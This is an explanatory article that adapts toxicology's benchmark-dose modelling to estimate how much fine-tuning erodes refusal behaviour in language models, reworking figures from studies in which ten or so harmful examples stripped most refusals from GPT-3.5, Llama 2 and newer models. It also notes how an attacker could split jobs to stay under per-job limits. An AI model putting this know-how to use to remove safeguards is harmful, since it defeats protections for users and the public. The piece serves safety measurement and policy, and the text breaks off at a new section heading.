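# Dose–response modelling of how fine-tuning erodes safety behaviour in language models

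## How fine-tuning changes a model, and how toxicologists set limits

Fine-tuning is the further training of a model that has already completed its main training. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, to a narrower job such as customer service or legal research. It can also weaken safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model, especially the tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some people weaken this behaviour deliberately, but it can also be a side effect of training on harmless material.

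Dose–response modelling comes from toxicology, the study of poisons. A toxicologist gives groups of animals different doses of a substance, counts how many in each group fall ill, and fits a curve relating dose to harm. Regulators use such curves to set limits for substances in food. Researchers can try the same method on fine-tuning, treating the amount of fine-tuning as the dose and the loss of safety behaviour measured afterwards as the response. Whether this yields reliable limits depends on details of both fields.

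### Examples, steps and learning rates

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It contains billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. In the usual kind of fine-tuning, each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the trainer wants. The training program calculates how improbable that answer is under the current weights. It also calculates the gradient, which is the set of directions in which the weights would have to move to make the answer more probable.

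The program takes the examples in small groups, or batches. A step is one update of the weights, computed from one batch, and in its simplest form it reads:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so the number of steps is the number of examples times the number of epochs, divided by the batch size. With two epochs and batches of 16, 6,000 examples take 750 steps and 160 examples take 20. A run is one complete fine-tuning of one model on one dataset, with one group of settings and one random seed (the number that fixes the order of the examples and other chance elements).

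The number of examples, the number of epochs and the learning rate are not interchangeable. Training on ten examples for ten epochs processes as many examples in total as training on a hundred examples once, but with far less variety. Raising the learning rate tenfold moves the weights much further over the same number of steps.

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, most of which are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then uses W + (alpha/r) × BA in place of W. The rank, r, is the length of the shorter side of B and A, and alpha is a scaling number that the user chooses. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is less than 1% as many.

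Kaplan (2026) used a typical fine-tuning setup in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He trained two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical question-answer pairs for two epochs, using LoRA with rank 16, alpha 64 and a learning rate of 0.00004. The answers were all correct in some runs, all subtly harmful in others, and a mix of the two in the rest.

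A model can be fine-tuned through a provider's service or, if it is open-weight, by the user alone. A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads examples, picks a few settings and gets access to the result, while the weights usually stay on the provider's computers. The provider can inspect the examples, cap the settings and test the new model before releasing it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and train further, so the user can run the training without a provider. Kaplan's runs fall between the two, because both models are open-weight but a commercial service, Together AI, did the training. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, argued in a 2024 policy brief that closed models with a fine-tuning service are much closer to open models in their risks than the labels suggest. The two routes still differ a great deal when it comes to setting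 limits, because someone has to enforce a limit and a user training alone has no provider to do so.

### Measuring the loss of refusal

A model refuses when it responds to a request, such as one for instructions to build a weapon, with an apology or a warning instead of an answer. Developers train this tendency into the model by updating its weights, and later updates can weaken it.

To measure the loss, researchers give the model the same list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and classify its replies. Classifying by hand is slow, so a second language model, called the judge, usually does it under written instructions. The harmful-response rate is the share of these requests that the model answers harmfully. Kaplan used 35 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and a judge that decided only whether the model had refused or complied. The judge agreed with reviewers on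 71 of the 72 replies checked. The unmodified Qwen model complied with 13% of the requests, compared with 21% after training on correct medical advice and 38% after training on the harmful advice.

Other studies score harm differently, so their rates are not directly comparable. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) counts a prompt as harmful when the highest harm probability recorded for it exceeds 0.4. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), a judge rates each reply from 1 (entirely harmless) to 5 (severely harmful). Counting every failure to refuse as harmful can overstate harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared two models after five epochs on Dolly, a general instruction dataset. On one prompt, the scoring tool marked both models as having fulfilled the request, although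 one reply was essentially harmless. The same model could also reply quite differently to the same prompt on different tries, so a single round of testing may mislead.

The measured response also depends on the test settings. Qwen3.5-9B can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Kaplan put new medical questions to the version trained on three-quarters harmful advice. It gave harmful answers to 2% of them with reasoning switched on and 42% with reasoning switched off, although the weights, and so the dose, were the same. Any figure for the response should therefore be reported with its scoring rule and test settings.

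### The highest dose without observed harm

Toxicologists distinguish continuous responses, which are measurements such as an organ's weight, from quantal responses, which are either present or absent, such as a tumour. Harmful-response rates are quantal data because the judge classifies each reply as harmful or not.

In the traditional analysis of such data, a statistician takes a few groups of animals, each given a different dose, and compares each group with a control group given none. The no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL, is the highest tested dose at which the comparison detects no significant harm, and regulators start from that dose when they set a limit.

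A NOAEL is a dose at which one particular study failed to detect an effect, but a small effect may well be there, so the name is easy to misread. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), from the UK's Committee on Toxicity (COT), which advises on chemicals in food and consumer products, describes the measure's weaknesses. The NOAEL has to be one of the doses the experimenters chose, and it uses data from only the control group and one or two others. It also tends to be higher when the study is small, because a small study misses more, so a company that runs a careless experiment gets a higher starting point for setting a limit than one that runs a careful experiment. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), the current guidance of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), puts the average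 effect at the NOAEL close to 10% for quantal responses.

Fine-tuning experiments can have this weakness severely. Kaplan calculated that a test of 35 harmful requests has an 80% chance of detecting a change in compliance only if the change is at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. After training on correct medical advice, compliance rose from 13% to 21%. This rise was within the noise, so a NOAEL analysis would have recorded the run as showing no observed harm.

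### The benchmark dose

The statistician Kenny Crump proposed an alternative in 1984. The analyst chooses a small amount of harm, called the benchmark response, and uses a fitted curve to find the dose that produces it, called the benchmark dose (BMD). In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its first official safe dose based on a BMD, for methylmercury.

For quantal data the guidance measures harm as extra risk:

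extra risk at dose d = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

P(d) is the probability of harm at dose d. The divisor is the share unaffected at dose zero, so an extra risk of 10% means that the dose harms a tenth of those who would otherwise have been unaffected. For a language model, it means that the fine-tuned model answers, on balance, a tenth of the harmful prompts that it used to refuse. The rise Kaplan reports for correct medical advice, from 12.9% to 21.4% before rounding, is an extra risk of 9.8%. This calculation, which Kaplan does not make, treats the unmodified model as dose zero and assumes that the measured rates are accurate.

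That is almost exactly the usual benchmark response. More and colleagues recommend 10% for quantal data, partly because most animal studies cannot detect a smaller response. They call the matching dose the BMD10. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* (2014) reports that benchmark responses between 1% and 10% are the most common in practice.

The analyst next checks that the data are sufficient to fit a curve. Without outside information, the EFSA method needs at least four doses, counting zero. Ideally, the responses fall into at least three distinguishable levels: the control level, the top level, and something in between. If every dose above zero already produces the full effect, the analyst can learn very little about the dose at which the effect began.

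Then comes the fitting. The guidance lists eight curves for quantal data. One of them, the log-logistic, and a simplified form of another, the one-hit, are enough to show what is at stake. The log-logistic curve, which the guidance lists in a rearranged form under the name Hill, is:

P(d) = p0 + (1 − p0) / (1 + exp(−a − b ln d))

The one-hit curve is the guidance's exponential curve with the power of the dose fixed at 1:

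P(d) = p0 + (1 − p0)(1 − exp(−kd))

In both curves, p0 is the background rate at dose zero. In the log-logistic curve, a and b together determine the dose that produces half the possible effect, and b sets how steeply the curve rises around that dose. The one-hit curve has only one other parameter, the potency k. The name comes from the idea that a single hit on a vulnerable target is enough to cause the effect, and that every unit of dose carries the same small chance of a hit. At low doses, the extra risk is nearly proportional to the dose. *Evaluating marginal likelihood approximations of dose-response relationship models* (Minewaki, Ohigashi and Sozu, 2024) includes the same curve under the name quantal-linear.

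Setting the extra risk to 10% and solving for d gives the benchmark dose, BMD10. For the one-hit curve, BMD10 = −ln(0.9)/k, or about 0.105/k. For the log-logistic curve, it is the half-effect dose divided by 9^(1/b). The table shows an invented case in which 100 training examples produce half the possible effect on every curve.

| Curve | BMD10 | Extra risk at 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| One-hit | 15 examples | 6.7% |
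| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 11 examples | 9.1% |
| Log-logistic, b = 2 | 33 examples | 1.0% |
| Log-logistic, b = 4 | 58 examples | 0.01% |

An experiment that tested only 0 and 100 examples could not distinguish these curves, even though their benchmark doses vary fivefold and their risks at 10 examples vary by a factor of several hundred. Estimating the risk at low doses therefore requires data from low doses. When b is below 1, the log-logistic curve is infinitely steep at dose zero, which many toxicologists find biologically unrealistic. EPA's software guide, *Dichotomous Endpoints*, recommends default restrictions that prevent this for the log-logistic and several other curves. EFSA warns against tight restrictions because they can bias the result.

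Since nobody knows which curve is right, EFSA's method averages them. Each curve yields a probability distribution for the benchmark dose, and the final distribution is a weighted mixture:

P(BMD | data) = sum over all curves of P(BMD | curve, data) × P(curve | data)

The weight P(curve | data) is the probability of that curve given the data. The curves usually start with equal weights, and those that fit the data better end up with larger ones. Calculating the weights involves integrals that software can only approximate. Minewaki and colleagues compared five approximations on four real datasets and found that the choice of approximation could change the weights and the benchmark dose. Bridge sampling had the smallest errors.

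Regulators care most about the lower bound on the benchmark dose, the BMDL. In the Bayesian version, there is a 95% probability that the true benchmark dose lies above it. EFSA's previous guidance, *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), gives an example with a continuous response. The fitted background is 8.7 and the benchmark response is a 5% increase, to 9.14. The curve reaches that level at a dose of 21.5, but regulators would start from the lower bound of 18 when setting the limit. A poor experiment widens the interval and lowers the BMDL, which removes the incentive to run small studies.

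Sometimes the interval is too wide to use. More and colleagues advise re-examining the estimate when the BMD is more than 20 times the BMDL, when the upper bound is more than 50 times the lower, or when the BMD is below a tenth of the lowest dose tested. They concede that these cut-offs have no theoretical basis.

### The Bayesian turn and its critics

EFSA recommended model averaging in 2017 and moved to Bayesian model averaging in 2022. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before the experiment, and updates it with the data. The result of one experiment can then serve as the prior for the next. This would be useful for fine-tuning, because experiments on one model could inform the analysis of its successor. But an informative prior centred on the wrong doses can bias the estimate, as More and colleagues found.

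*A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes the statistical method behind EFSA's current software and compares it with the older one. Two of the paper's four authors work at EFSA. In simulations modelled on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, 83% of the Bayesian estimates met EFSA's criterion that the upper bound be less than 50 times the lower, compared with 3% of the older method's estimates. The criterion concerns only the width of the interval, and a narrow interval can still miss the true value. In another case, a small and poorly designed experiment, the older method's interval changed with the number of simulated repetitions the analyst chose, while the Bayesian interval stayed stable. That case is probably more relevant here, because fine-tuning experiments often have few doses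 and few runs.

COT recommended in February 2026 that the benchmark dose complement the NOAEL for now rather than replace it. Members worried that people would use "black box" software without understanding its output, and that analysts would keep only the datasets that suit the models. The EPA still prefers to pick a single well-fitting curve, so two agencies can calculate different values from the same animal data.

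### From a starting dose to a limit

Whichever starting dose the regulator adopts, the limit has the same general form:

limit = starting dose / (U1 × U2 × …)

Each U is an uncertainty factor, a number that allows for something the test did not cover, such as the difference between a rat and a person. If the BMDL for some model were 40 examples and the factors multiplied to 10, the limit would be 4 examples. (These numbers are invented; the sizes of real factors, and what they might correspond to in language models, need evidence about how much models differ.)

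Dividing a risky dose by these factors does not automatically make it harmless. EPA (2015), answering questions from trainees, explained that the factors are used because the risk at a NOAEL or a BMDL is generally not zero. More and colleagues apply the same factors to a NOAEL as to a BMDL. When the data are too sparse to set a limit, toxicologists may report only the margin of exposure, which is the starting dose divided by the dose people receive. A fine-tuning service could similarly compare a BMDL with the jobs its customers submit.

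### Doses and responses already in AI research

The mathematics of benchmark doses does not require the subject to be an animal. *Bayesian Benchmark Dose Analysis* defines risk for a "subject, object, or system" exposed to a hazard, and More and colleagues think the approach could reasonably extend to other areas, provided that the response keeps moving in one direction as the dose increases and that the harm is defined relative to a background. But searches up to early December 2026 found no published work that computes a benchmark dose for fine-tuning or divides one by uncertainty factors.

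Several papers come close to modelling the dose–response relationship between fine-tuning and safety behaviour. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) fits a logistic curve and reports the dose with a 50% effect, but its dose is text inserted into a model's input, without any training. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) tests for a threshold, but its dose is the share of safety-trained agents in a group. Kaplan comes closer, using a series of known doses of harmful training data and reporting an interval for the response at each dose.

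*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) varied the dose of fine-tuning by training an already fine-tuned model on 500 or 1,000 further examples, and scored 240 replies to HarmBench requests at each dose. In one variant, labelled Subordinate, the harmful-response rate was 3.8% before the further training, 26.2% after 500 examples and 21.7% after 1,000. A standard statistical test confirms a trend, but it does not estimate the dose at which the harmful-response rate reaches a given level.

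A benchmark dose would be hard to extract from these data. The following figures are new calculations that treat the model before the extra examples as dose zero. The extra risk is 23% at 500 examples and 19% at 1,000. A one-hit curve drawn through the 500-example result puts the BMD10 near 200 examples, but it also predicts an extra risk of 41% at 1,000, more than twice what the experiment found. The results at the two higher doses differ significantly from the result at dose zero but not from each other. More and colleagues single out this pattern as uninformative about the benchmark dose, because the rise happened somewhere below the lowest non-zero dose tested.

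### Where the analogy strains

A toxicologist can usually state a dose as one number, such as milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The dose of fine-tuning has several dimensions, and studies differ in which one they vary. Kaplan holds the training set at 6,000 examples and varies the harmful share, so a 25% dose means 1,500 harmful answers and 4,500 correct ones. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), which studied models that take images as well as text, found that misalignment rose with the harmful share and with the LoRA rank. With only a tenth of the data harmful, the misalignment score rose from about 1 to 39. Researchers can fit a curve to one dimension by holding the others fixed, but the resulting benchmark dose applies only at those settings and does not cover a customer who doubles the learning rate.

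*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives a lower bound on the loss of alignment. Early in training, this bound grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the bound by sixteen. If the harmful-response rate grew in the same way, which the derivation does not establish, the dose–response curve would start out like the log-logistic with b = 4 and very unlike the one-hit curve.

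A more basic problem is that every curve in the EFSA set assumes the response rises steadily, and it may not. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones can strengthen the effect. In one comparison, the trained behaviour appeared at a rate of 70% with 4,743 poisoned examples among 95,257 clean ones, and at 26% with 150,000 of each. More openly harmful material also doesn't always do more damage. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, broad misbehaviour peaked with bad medical advice and was well below that peak with advice on extreme sports, the most explicitly harmful set, though this result comes from a single seed. Toxicologists sometimes drop the highest doses when a second effect, such as early death, interferes with the first, but it is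 less clear what would justify dropping them here.

It is also unclear what counts as an individual when the method is applied to language models. Fifty rats give fifty separate responses to a dose, but fifty test prompts put to one fine-tuned model give replies from a single training run, and another run with a different seed might shift them all together. The nearest equivalent in toxicology is a litter, whose pups tend to be alike because they share a mother. More and colleagues warn that ignoring such clustering makes the intervals too narrow, and they provide a version of the method that accounts for it. To use that version on language models, an experimenter would have to repeat the fine-tuning runs at each dose as well as add prompts.

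The last difference is that some people who fine-tune a model want to remove its refusals, whereas toxicologists who set limits on a food contaminant assume that producers and consumers would rather avoid the harm, or at least have nothing to gain from it. Someone who wants the refusals gone can choose the most potent examples and the highest learning rate on offer, and split the work into several jobs that each stay under the limit. A benchmark dose measured on ordinary training data would then be too high, and a limit meant to stop deliberate attacks would have to be based on the worst data and settings an attacker could find. If the model's weights are open, the attacker can ignore any limit.

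## Ten harmful examples: the 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat lost most of their refusals after training on a hundred harmful examples or fewer. Both models are now several generations old, so the results are out of date as a description of chatbots. They are still a good first test of whether a fine-tuning experiment can yield a benchmark dose, because the researchers varied the number of examples and the number of epochs separately and reported a rate for each.

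### The experiment

Each training example paired a harmful instruction with a harmful answer. The researchers drew 10, 50 or 100 examples from a collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour in chatbots, checked by hand that each was harmful, and trained for five epochs. For GPT-3.5 they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which at the time let customers set only the number of epochs. Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20. They fine-tuned Llama 2 themselves, updating all the weights with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of ten, so training on ten examples took five steps, one per epoch.

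The test consisted of 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training data, with 30 in each of 11 categories. The researchers took the categories, which include malware, fraud and physical harm, from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. (In the 2024 conference version of the paper, the test is called HEx-PHI and is available to vetted researchers.) GPT-4 received the company's policy, the instruction, the reply and a set of scoring rules, and scored the reply from 1, for a refusal, to 5, for full compliance. The harmful-response rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

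| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

GPT-4 was a reasonably good judge. Four of the paper's authors scored 400 replies themselves and compared their scores with GPT-4's using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, with a threshold of 3. The rates in the table use a threshold of 5, for which the paper reports no kappa.

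A cruder method counts a reply as harmful if it contains none of 49 set phrases, such as "I'm sorry", that usually signal a refusal. Applied to the same GPT-3.5 replies, it gives rates of 77%, 80% and 91% for the three doses. These rates rise with each increase in dose, whereas GPT-4's scores dip at the middle dose. At ten examples the two methods differ by 12 points, which is enough to affect any curve drawn through the points.

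Qi and colleagues also found that training on harmless data weakened safety behaviour, though less than training on harmful examples did. Stanford HAI based its 2024 warning about fine-tuning services on their paper.

### Newer models

Researchers have since repeated the basic result on newer open-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned several of them on ten harmful examples each, using ordinary LoRA. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, then answered more than 70% of the harmful prompts in each of three test sets. Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen-14B, both from Alibaba, also lost most of their refusals, so model size gave little protection.

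Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for three epochs on 5,000 examples, mostly from a news-sorting task, of which none, 5% or 10% were harmful. They used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to identify harmful responses. On HarmBench, the harmful-response rate was 7% before training, 8% after training on the clean data, 93% with 250 harmful examples and 95% with 500. For Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-9B, the rate was between 77% and 87% after training on mathematics problems mixed with 500 harmful examples.

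These doses are all too high for estimating a benchmark dose. The harmful-response rate rises from nearly zero with no harmful examples to nearly 100% at the smallest number tested, as it did for GPT-3.5 in 2023. Researchers usually run such experiments to show that an attack works or that a defence stops it, and a dose with a large effect suits either purpose.

There is less evidence on commercial services. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, researchers at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service in 2025 and found that the model became less harmful. They saw a safety evaluation mentioned in the job's log and inferred that OpenAI had added safeguards. But they used harmless data, so the result doesn't show what effect ten harmful examples would have had. It does suggest that OpenAI has changed its service since the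 GPT-3.5 experiments.

### A benchmark dose from the Llama figures

The benchmark doses below are new calculations, as Qi and colleagues did not calculate any. Dose zero is the unmodified model, the dose is the number of harmful examples (always at five epochs), and the benchmark response is an extra risk of 10%.

The Llama series appears usable because it meets the minimum in EFSA's guidance, with four doses, counting zero, and three clearly different levels of response. The extra risk is (50.0 − 0.3) / (100 − 0.3), or 49.8%, at ten examples and 80.2% at 50.

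One point is enough to fix the one-hit curve. Drawn through the result at ten examples, it gives:

k = −ln(1 − 0.498) / 10 = 0.069

BMD10 = 0.105 / 0.069 = 1.5 examples

The log-logistic curve needs two points. If E is the extra risk, the curve makes ln(E / (1 − E)) a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. That quantity is −0.01 at ten examples and 1.40 at 50, so the slope is:

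b = (1.40 + 0.01) / (ln 50 − ln 10) = 0.87

The half-effect dose is 10.1 examples, and dividing it by 9^(1/0.87) gives a BMD10 of about 0.8 examples.

Both estimates are far below ten examples, the lowest dose tested. The choice between them matters in practice because a model can't be trained on 0.8 of an example. A single harmful example already exceeds the benchmark response if the log-logistic curve is right, but not if the one-hit curve is. The choice of curve also determines whether EFSA's warning about benchmark doses far below the tested range applies, since the cut-off here is one example.

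Neither curve fits well. The one-hit curve predicts an extra risk of 97% at 50 examples, where the measured value was 80%. The log-logistic curve was made to pass through that point, but it predicts 88% at 100 examples, where the measured value was again 80%. Its b is also below 1, which EPA's software doesn't allow by default. With b fixed at 1, the smallest value allowed by default, a curve through the ten-example point gives a BMD10 of 1.1 examples.

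The curves fit poorly because both eventually climb to 100%, while Llama's harmful-response rate stopped rising at about 80%. The rate was nearly the same, 80.6%, when the researchers trained on the 100 examples with LoRA instead of updating all the weights. The test and its strict scoring may explain this ceiling more than the model does, because the model trained on 100 examples answered 96% of the requests in AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, where responses are scored by checking for set phrases.

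Suppose the curve levels off at an extra risk of 80%. The results at 50 and 100 examples then show only the height of the plateau, and the result at ten examples is the only one on the slope. Both a gentle curve and a steep one can pass through that point. The table shows how much the estimates vary, and its last column gives the extra risk each curve predicts after training on a single harmful example.

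| Curve | Fitted to | BMD10 | Extra risk at 1 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | 10, 50 and 100 examples | 0.35 examples | 18% |
| Log-logistic | 10 and 50 examples | 0.8 examples | 12% |
| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 10 examples | 1.1 examples | 9% |
| One-hit | 10 examples | 1.5 examples | 7% |
| Log-logistic, b = 2, levelling off at 80% | 10 examples | 2.9 examples | 1.3% |
| Log-logistic, b = 4, levelling off at 80% | 10 examples | 5.4 examples | 0.01% |

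The last two curves fit best, coming within about two percentage points of every result, and they give the highest benchmark doses. But we cannot distinguish b = 2 from b = 4 with these data, so the close fit does not justify adopting either benchmark dose. The estimates differ by a factor of 15, and an experiment with two or three examples would have ruled out most of them. Averaging the curves, as EFSA does, would not solve this problem, because the weights would mostly reflect how well each curve fits the plateau, which gives almost no information about the bottom of the curve.

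The GPT-3.5 series is worse for estimating a BMD10. A one-hit curve through its ten-example result gives a BMD10 of about half an example. No rising log-logistic curve can pass through the results at 10 and 50 examples, because the rate falls slightly between them. A log-logistic curve through the results at 10 and 100 examples is so flat that its BMD10 is a few trillionths of an example. That estimate is worthless, but software would report it without a warning.

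Going from 100 examples to ten cut Llama's training from 50 steps to five. Going from ten examples to one would reduce variety but still leave five steps, provided that the program accepts an incomplete batch, because each epoch would still take one step. A curve fitted above ten examples, where examples and steps fall together, may therefore predict the effect of smaller doses poorly, and only running the experiment would show whether it does.

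### A better-spaced series

The paper's second series is more informative, at least for GPT-3.5. This time the researchers wrote ten examples that contained no explicitly harmful text and fine-tuned on them for different numbers of epochs, using the same test and judge as before.

| Epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
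| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

For GPT-3.5, an extra risk of 10% lies between two tested doses, three epochs and five. The background is zero, so the extra risk equals the harmful-response rate. The log-logistic calculation from before gives:

b = (ln(0.491 / 0.509) − ln(0.073 / 0.927)) / (ln 5 − ln 3) = 4.9

BMD10 = 3.2 epochs

The log-probit curve uses the normal distribution (the bell curve) instead of the logistic formula, again on a logarithmic scale of dose. It also gives 3.2 epochs, and a straight line between the two points gives 3.1. The choice of formula hardly matters when the tested doses produce responses on either side of the benchmark response, because the curves differ little between those points.

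The series also rules out a one-hit curve, which assumes a constant risk per epoch. Fitted through the five-epoch result, that curve predicts a harmful-response rate of 33% at three epochs, more than four times the observed rate. The first few epochs did much less damage than the next few. This does not establish a threshold, because a steep log-logistic curve predicts at least a small effect at every dose above zero, and even the lowest dose in the table had a measurable effect.

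The estimate depends on the scoring method. With the set-phrase method, GPT-3.5's rates are 10.6% at three epochs and 46.7% at five, and the log-logistic BMD10 falls to 2.95 epochs. The estimate also depends on OpenAI's settings, so 3.2 epochs is a benchmark dose for those ten examples on that service in 2023.

Little of this carried over to Llama 2. Fine-tuned on the same ten examples, it already answered more than half of the harmful prompts after three epochs (three training steps for this model). The rate then rose to 72% before falling to 68%. The spacing of epoch counts that suited GPT-3.5 therefore produced no result near 10% for Llama 2.

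### Why 330 prompts are not 330 subjects

Regulators would start from the lower bound, not from the estimate of 3.2 epochs. The simplest calculation treats the 330 replies at each dose as independent, like 330 animals that each fell ill or stayed well. By the usual approximation, the 95% lower bound is then about 3.0 epochs. The interval is too narrow to believe, because changing the scoring method alone moved the estimate slightly below that bound.

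All 330 replies at a given dose came from one trained model. If chance during training made that model slightly more compliant than usual, it would affect the replies to many prompts at once. Testing more prompts would measure that model more precisely, but it would not show what a second run with the same data and settings would have produced. This matters because a limit for a fine-tuning service has to cover customers' future runs.

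The proper unit of analysis is the training run rather than the individual reply, just as it is the litter rather than the pup in experiments that dose pregnant animals, because the mother received the dose. The GPT-3.5 series has only one run at each dose, so it gives no indication of how much runs at the same dose differ.

Other experiments give some idea of how much results vary with the random seed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports three runs of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmless dataset that differed only in their seeds. The harmful-response rates were 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2%. A second judge model gave 56.2%, 33.3% and 44.4%, so the differences do not come from erratic judging. The standard deviation between runs was 12 points, whereas 330 prompts per run would give less than three if the replies were independent.

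The variation isn't always so large. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, the researchers fine-tuned two models on each of two datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and tested them on 440 prompts after every epoch. The widest gap between seeds, out of many comparisons, was between harmful-response rates of 73% and 82%, and chance in the wording of individual replies could account for a good part of it. The researchers still concluded that multiple runs are necessary despite the cost, and they asked reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than one run each of five models.

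A standard formula shows what clustering does to the precision of a measured rate p:

(standard error)² = p(1 − p) / (R × m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

R is the number of runs, m is the number of prompts in each run, and ρ is the correlation between replies from the same run. ρ is 0 if replies from the same run are no more alike than replies from different runs, and 1 if each run's replies are either all harmful or all harmless. The three Llama-3.1 runs imply a ρ of roughly 0.06, assuming a test of about 300 prompts. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only three runs, and the value for GPT-3.5 could be quite different.

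The formula multiplies the correlation by the number of replies per run, so even a correlation of 0.06 has a large effect with 330 prompts. The variance is about 21 times what it would be for independent replies, so 330 replies from one run carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. In a litter of ten pups, the same correlation would be nearly negligible, raising the variance by only about half. The table applies this correlation to a true rate of 10%, with different prompts in each run.

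| Design at one dose | Replies in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 330 prompts | 330 | 7.5 points |
| 1 run, 1,650 prompts | 1,650 | 7.4 points |
| 5 runs, 330 prompts each | 1,650 | 3.4 points |
| 10 runs, 33 prompts each | 330 | 2.8 points |

Testing the same model on five times as many prompts barely reduces the error, but spreading the original 330 prompts over ten models cuts it by more than half, with no extra replies to judge.

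This means the GPT-3.5 result of 7.3% at three epochs could easily be several points away from the average over many runs. If the average were 15%, with the five-epoch result unchanged, the log-logistic BMD10 would be 2.6 epochs. If it were 2%, the BMD10 would be 3.8 epochs. Both cases are plausible, and 2.6 is well below the supposed lower bound of 3.0. With one run at each dose, nobody can calculate a proper bound from these data alone. An analyst could use a value of ρ from other experiments, but the bound would then depend mainly on that value.

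### What a usable experiment needs

The first requirement is to test doses just below and just above the one that produces the benchmark response. A few single runs before the main experiment can locate this region. For GPT-3.5 and the ten examples in the epoch series, sensible doses would have been one, two, three, four and five epochs. Qi and colleagues mention a one-epoch run in their method description, but their results start at three epochs.

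Experiments on Llama need much smaller doses, which are harder to arrange. With ten examples in batches of ten, one epoch is a single step, the shortest possible run. If that step causes more than 10% extra risk, the experimenter has to lower the learning rate or dilute the harmful examples with harmless ones. Either option changes what the dose means, so the experimenter should choose between them in advance.

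The second requirement is to repeat the complete run several times at every dose and to decide what should differ between runs. Changing only the order of the examples measures chance variation from the training process. Drawing new examples each time also captures variation between datasets, which is closer to what a service faces when many customers upload their own files. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) varies the training examples, test prompts, initial LoRA weights and batch order from seed to seed. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) uses five seeds, each with freshly drawn training data and a new initialisation, and tests every model on 420 harmful prompts. Within each seed, all the training methods it compares receive the same data, so differences in the data drawn cannot favour one method. An experimenter comparing doses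 could do something similar with nested datasets, in which the ten examples of the larger dose include the five of the smaller.

Cost hardly justifies skipping repeat runs on datasets this small. At $0.20 per job, five runs at each of five doses would have cost about $5 in training fees on GPT-3.5. Cost is a better reason with larger datasets. The Canadian researchers paid $17.42 for each GPT-4o-mini run on one dataset of 14,624 examples and $37.95 on another of the same size with longer texts, and they repeated only the cheaper one.

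The shallower the curve, the more runs are needed to estimate the benchmark dose precisely. With five runs and the correlation assumed above, the standard error at a rate of 10% is 3.4 points. On a curve as steep as the one for GPT-3.5, an error of that size shifts the estimated benchmark dose by about 8%, or a quarter of an epoch. On a log-logistic curve with b = 1, it shifts the estimate by nearly 40%, and matching the precision of the GPT-3.5 estimate would take about 100 runs at that dose instead of five.

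## Harmless training data: learning rate and number of steps

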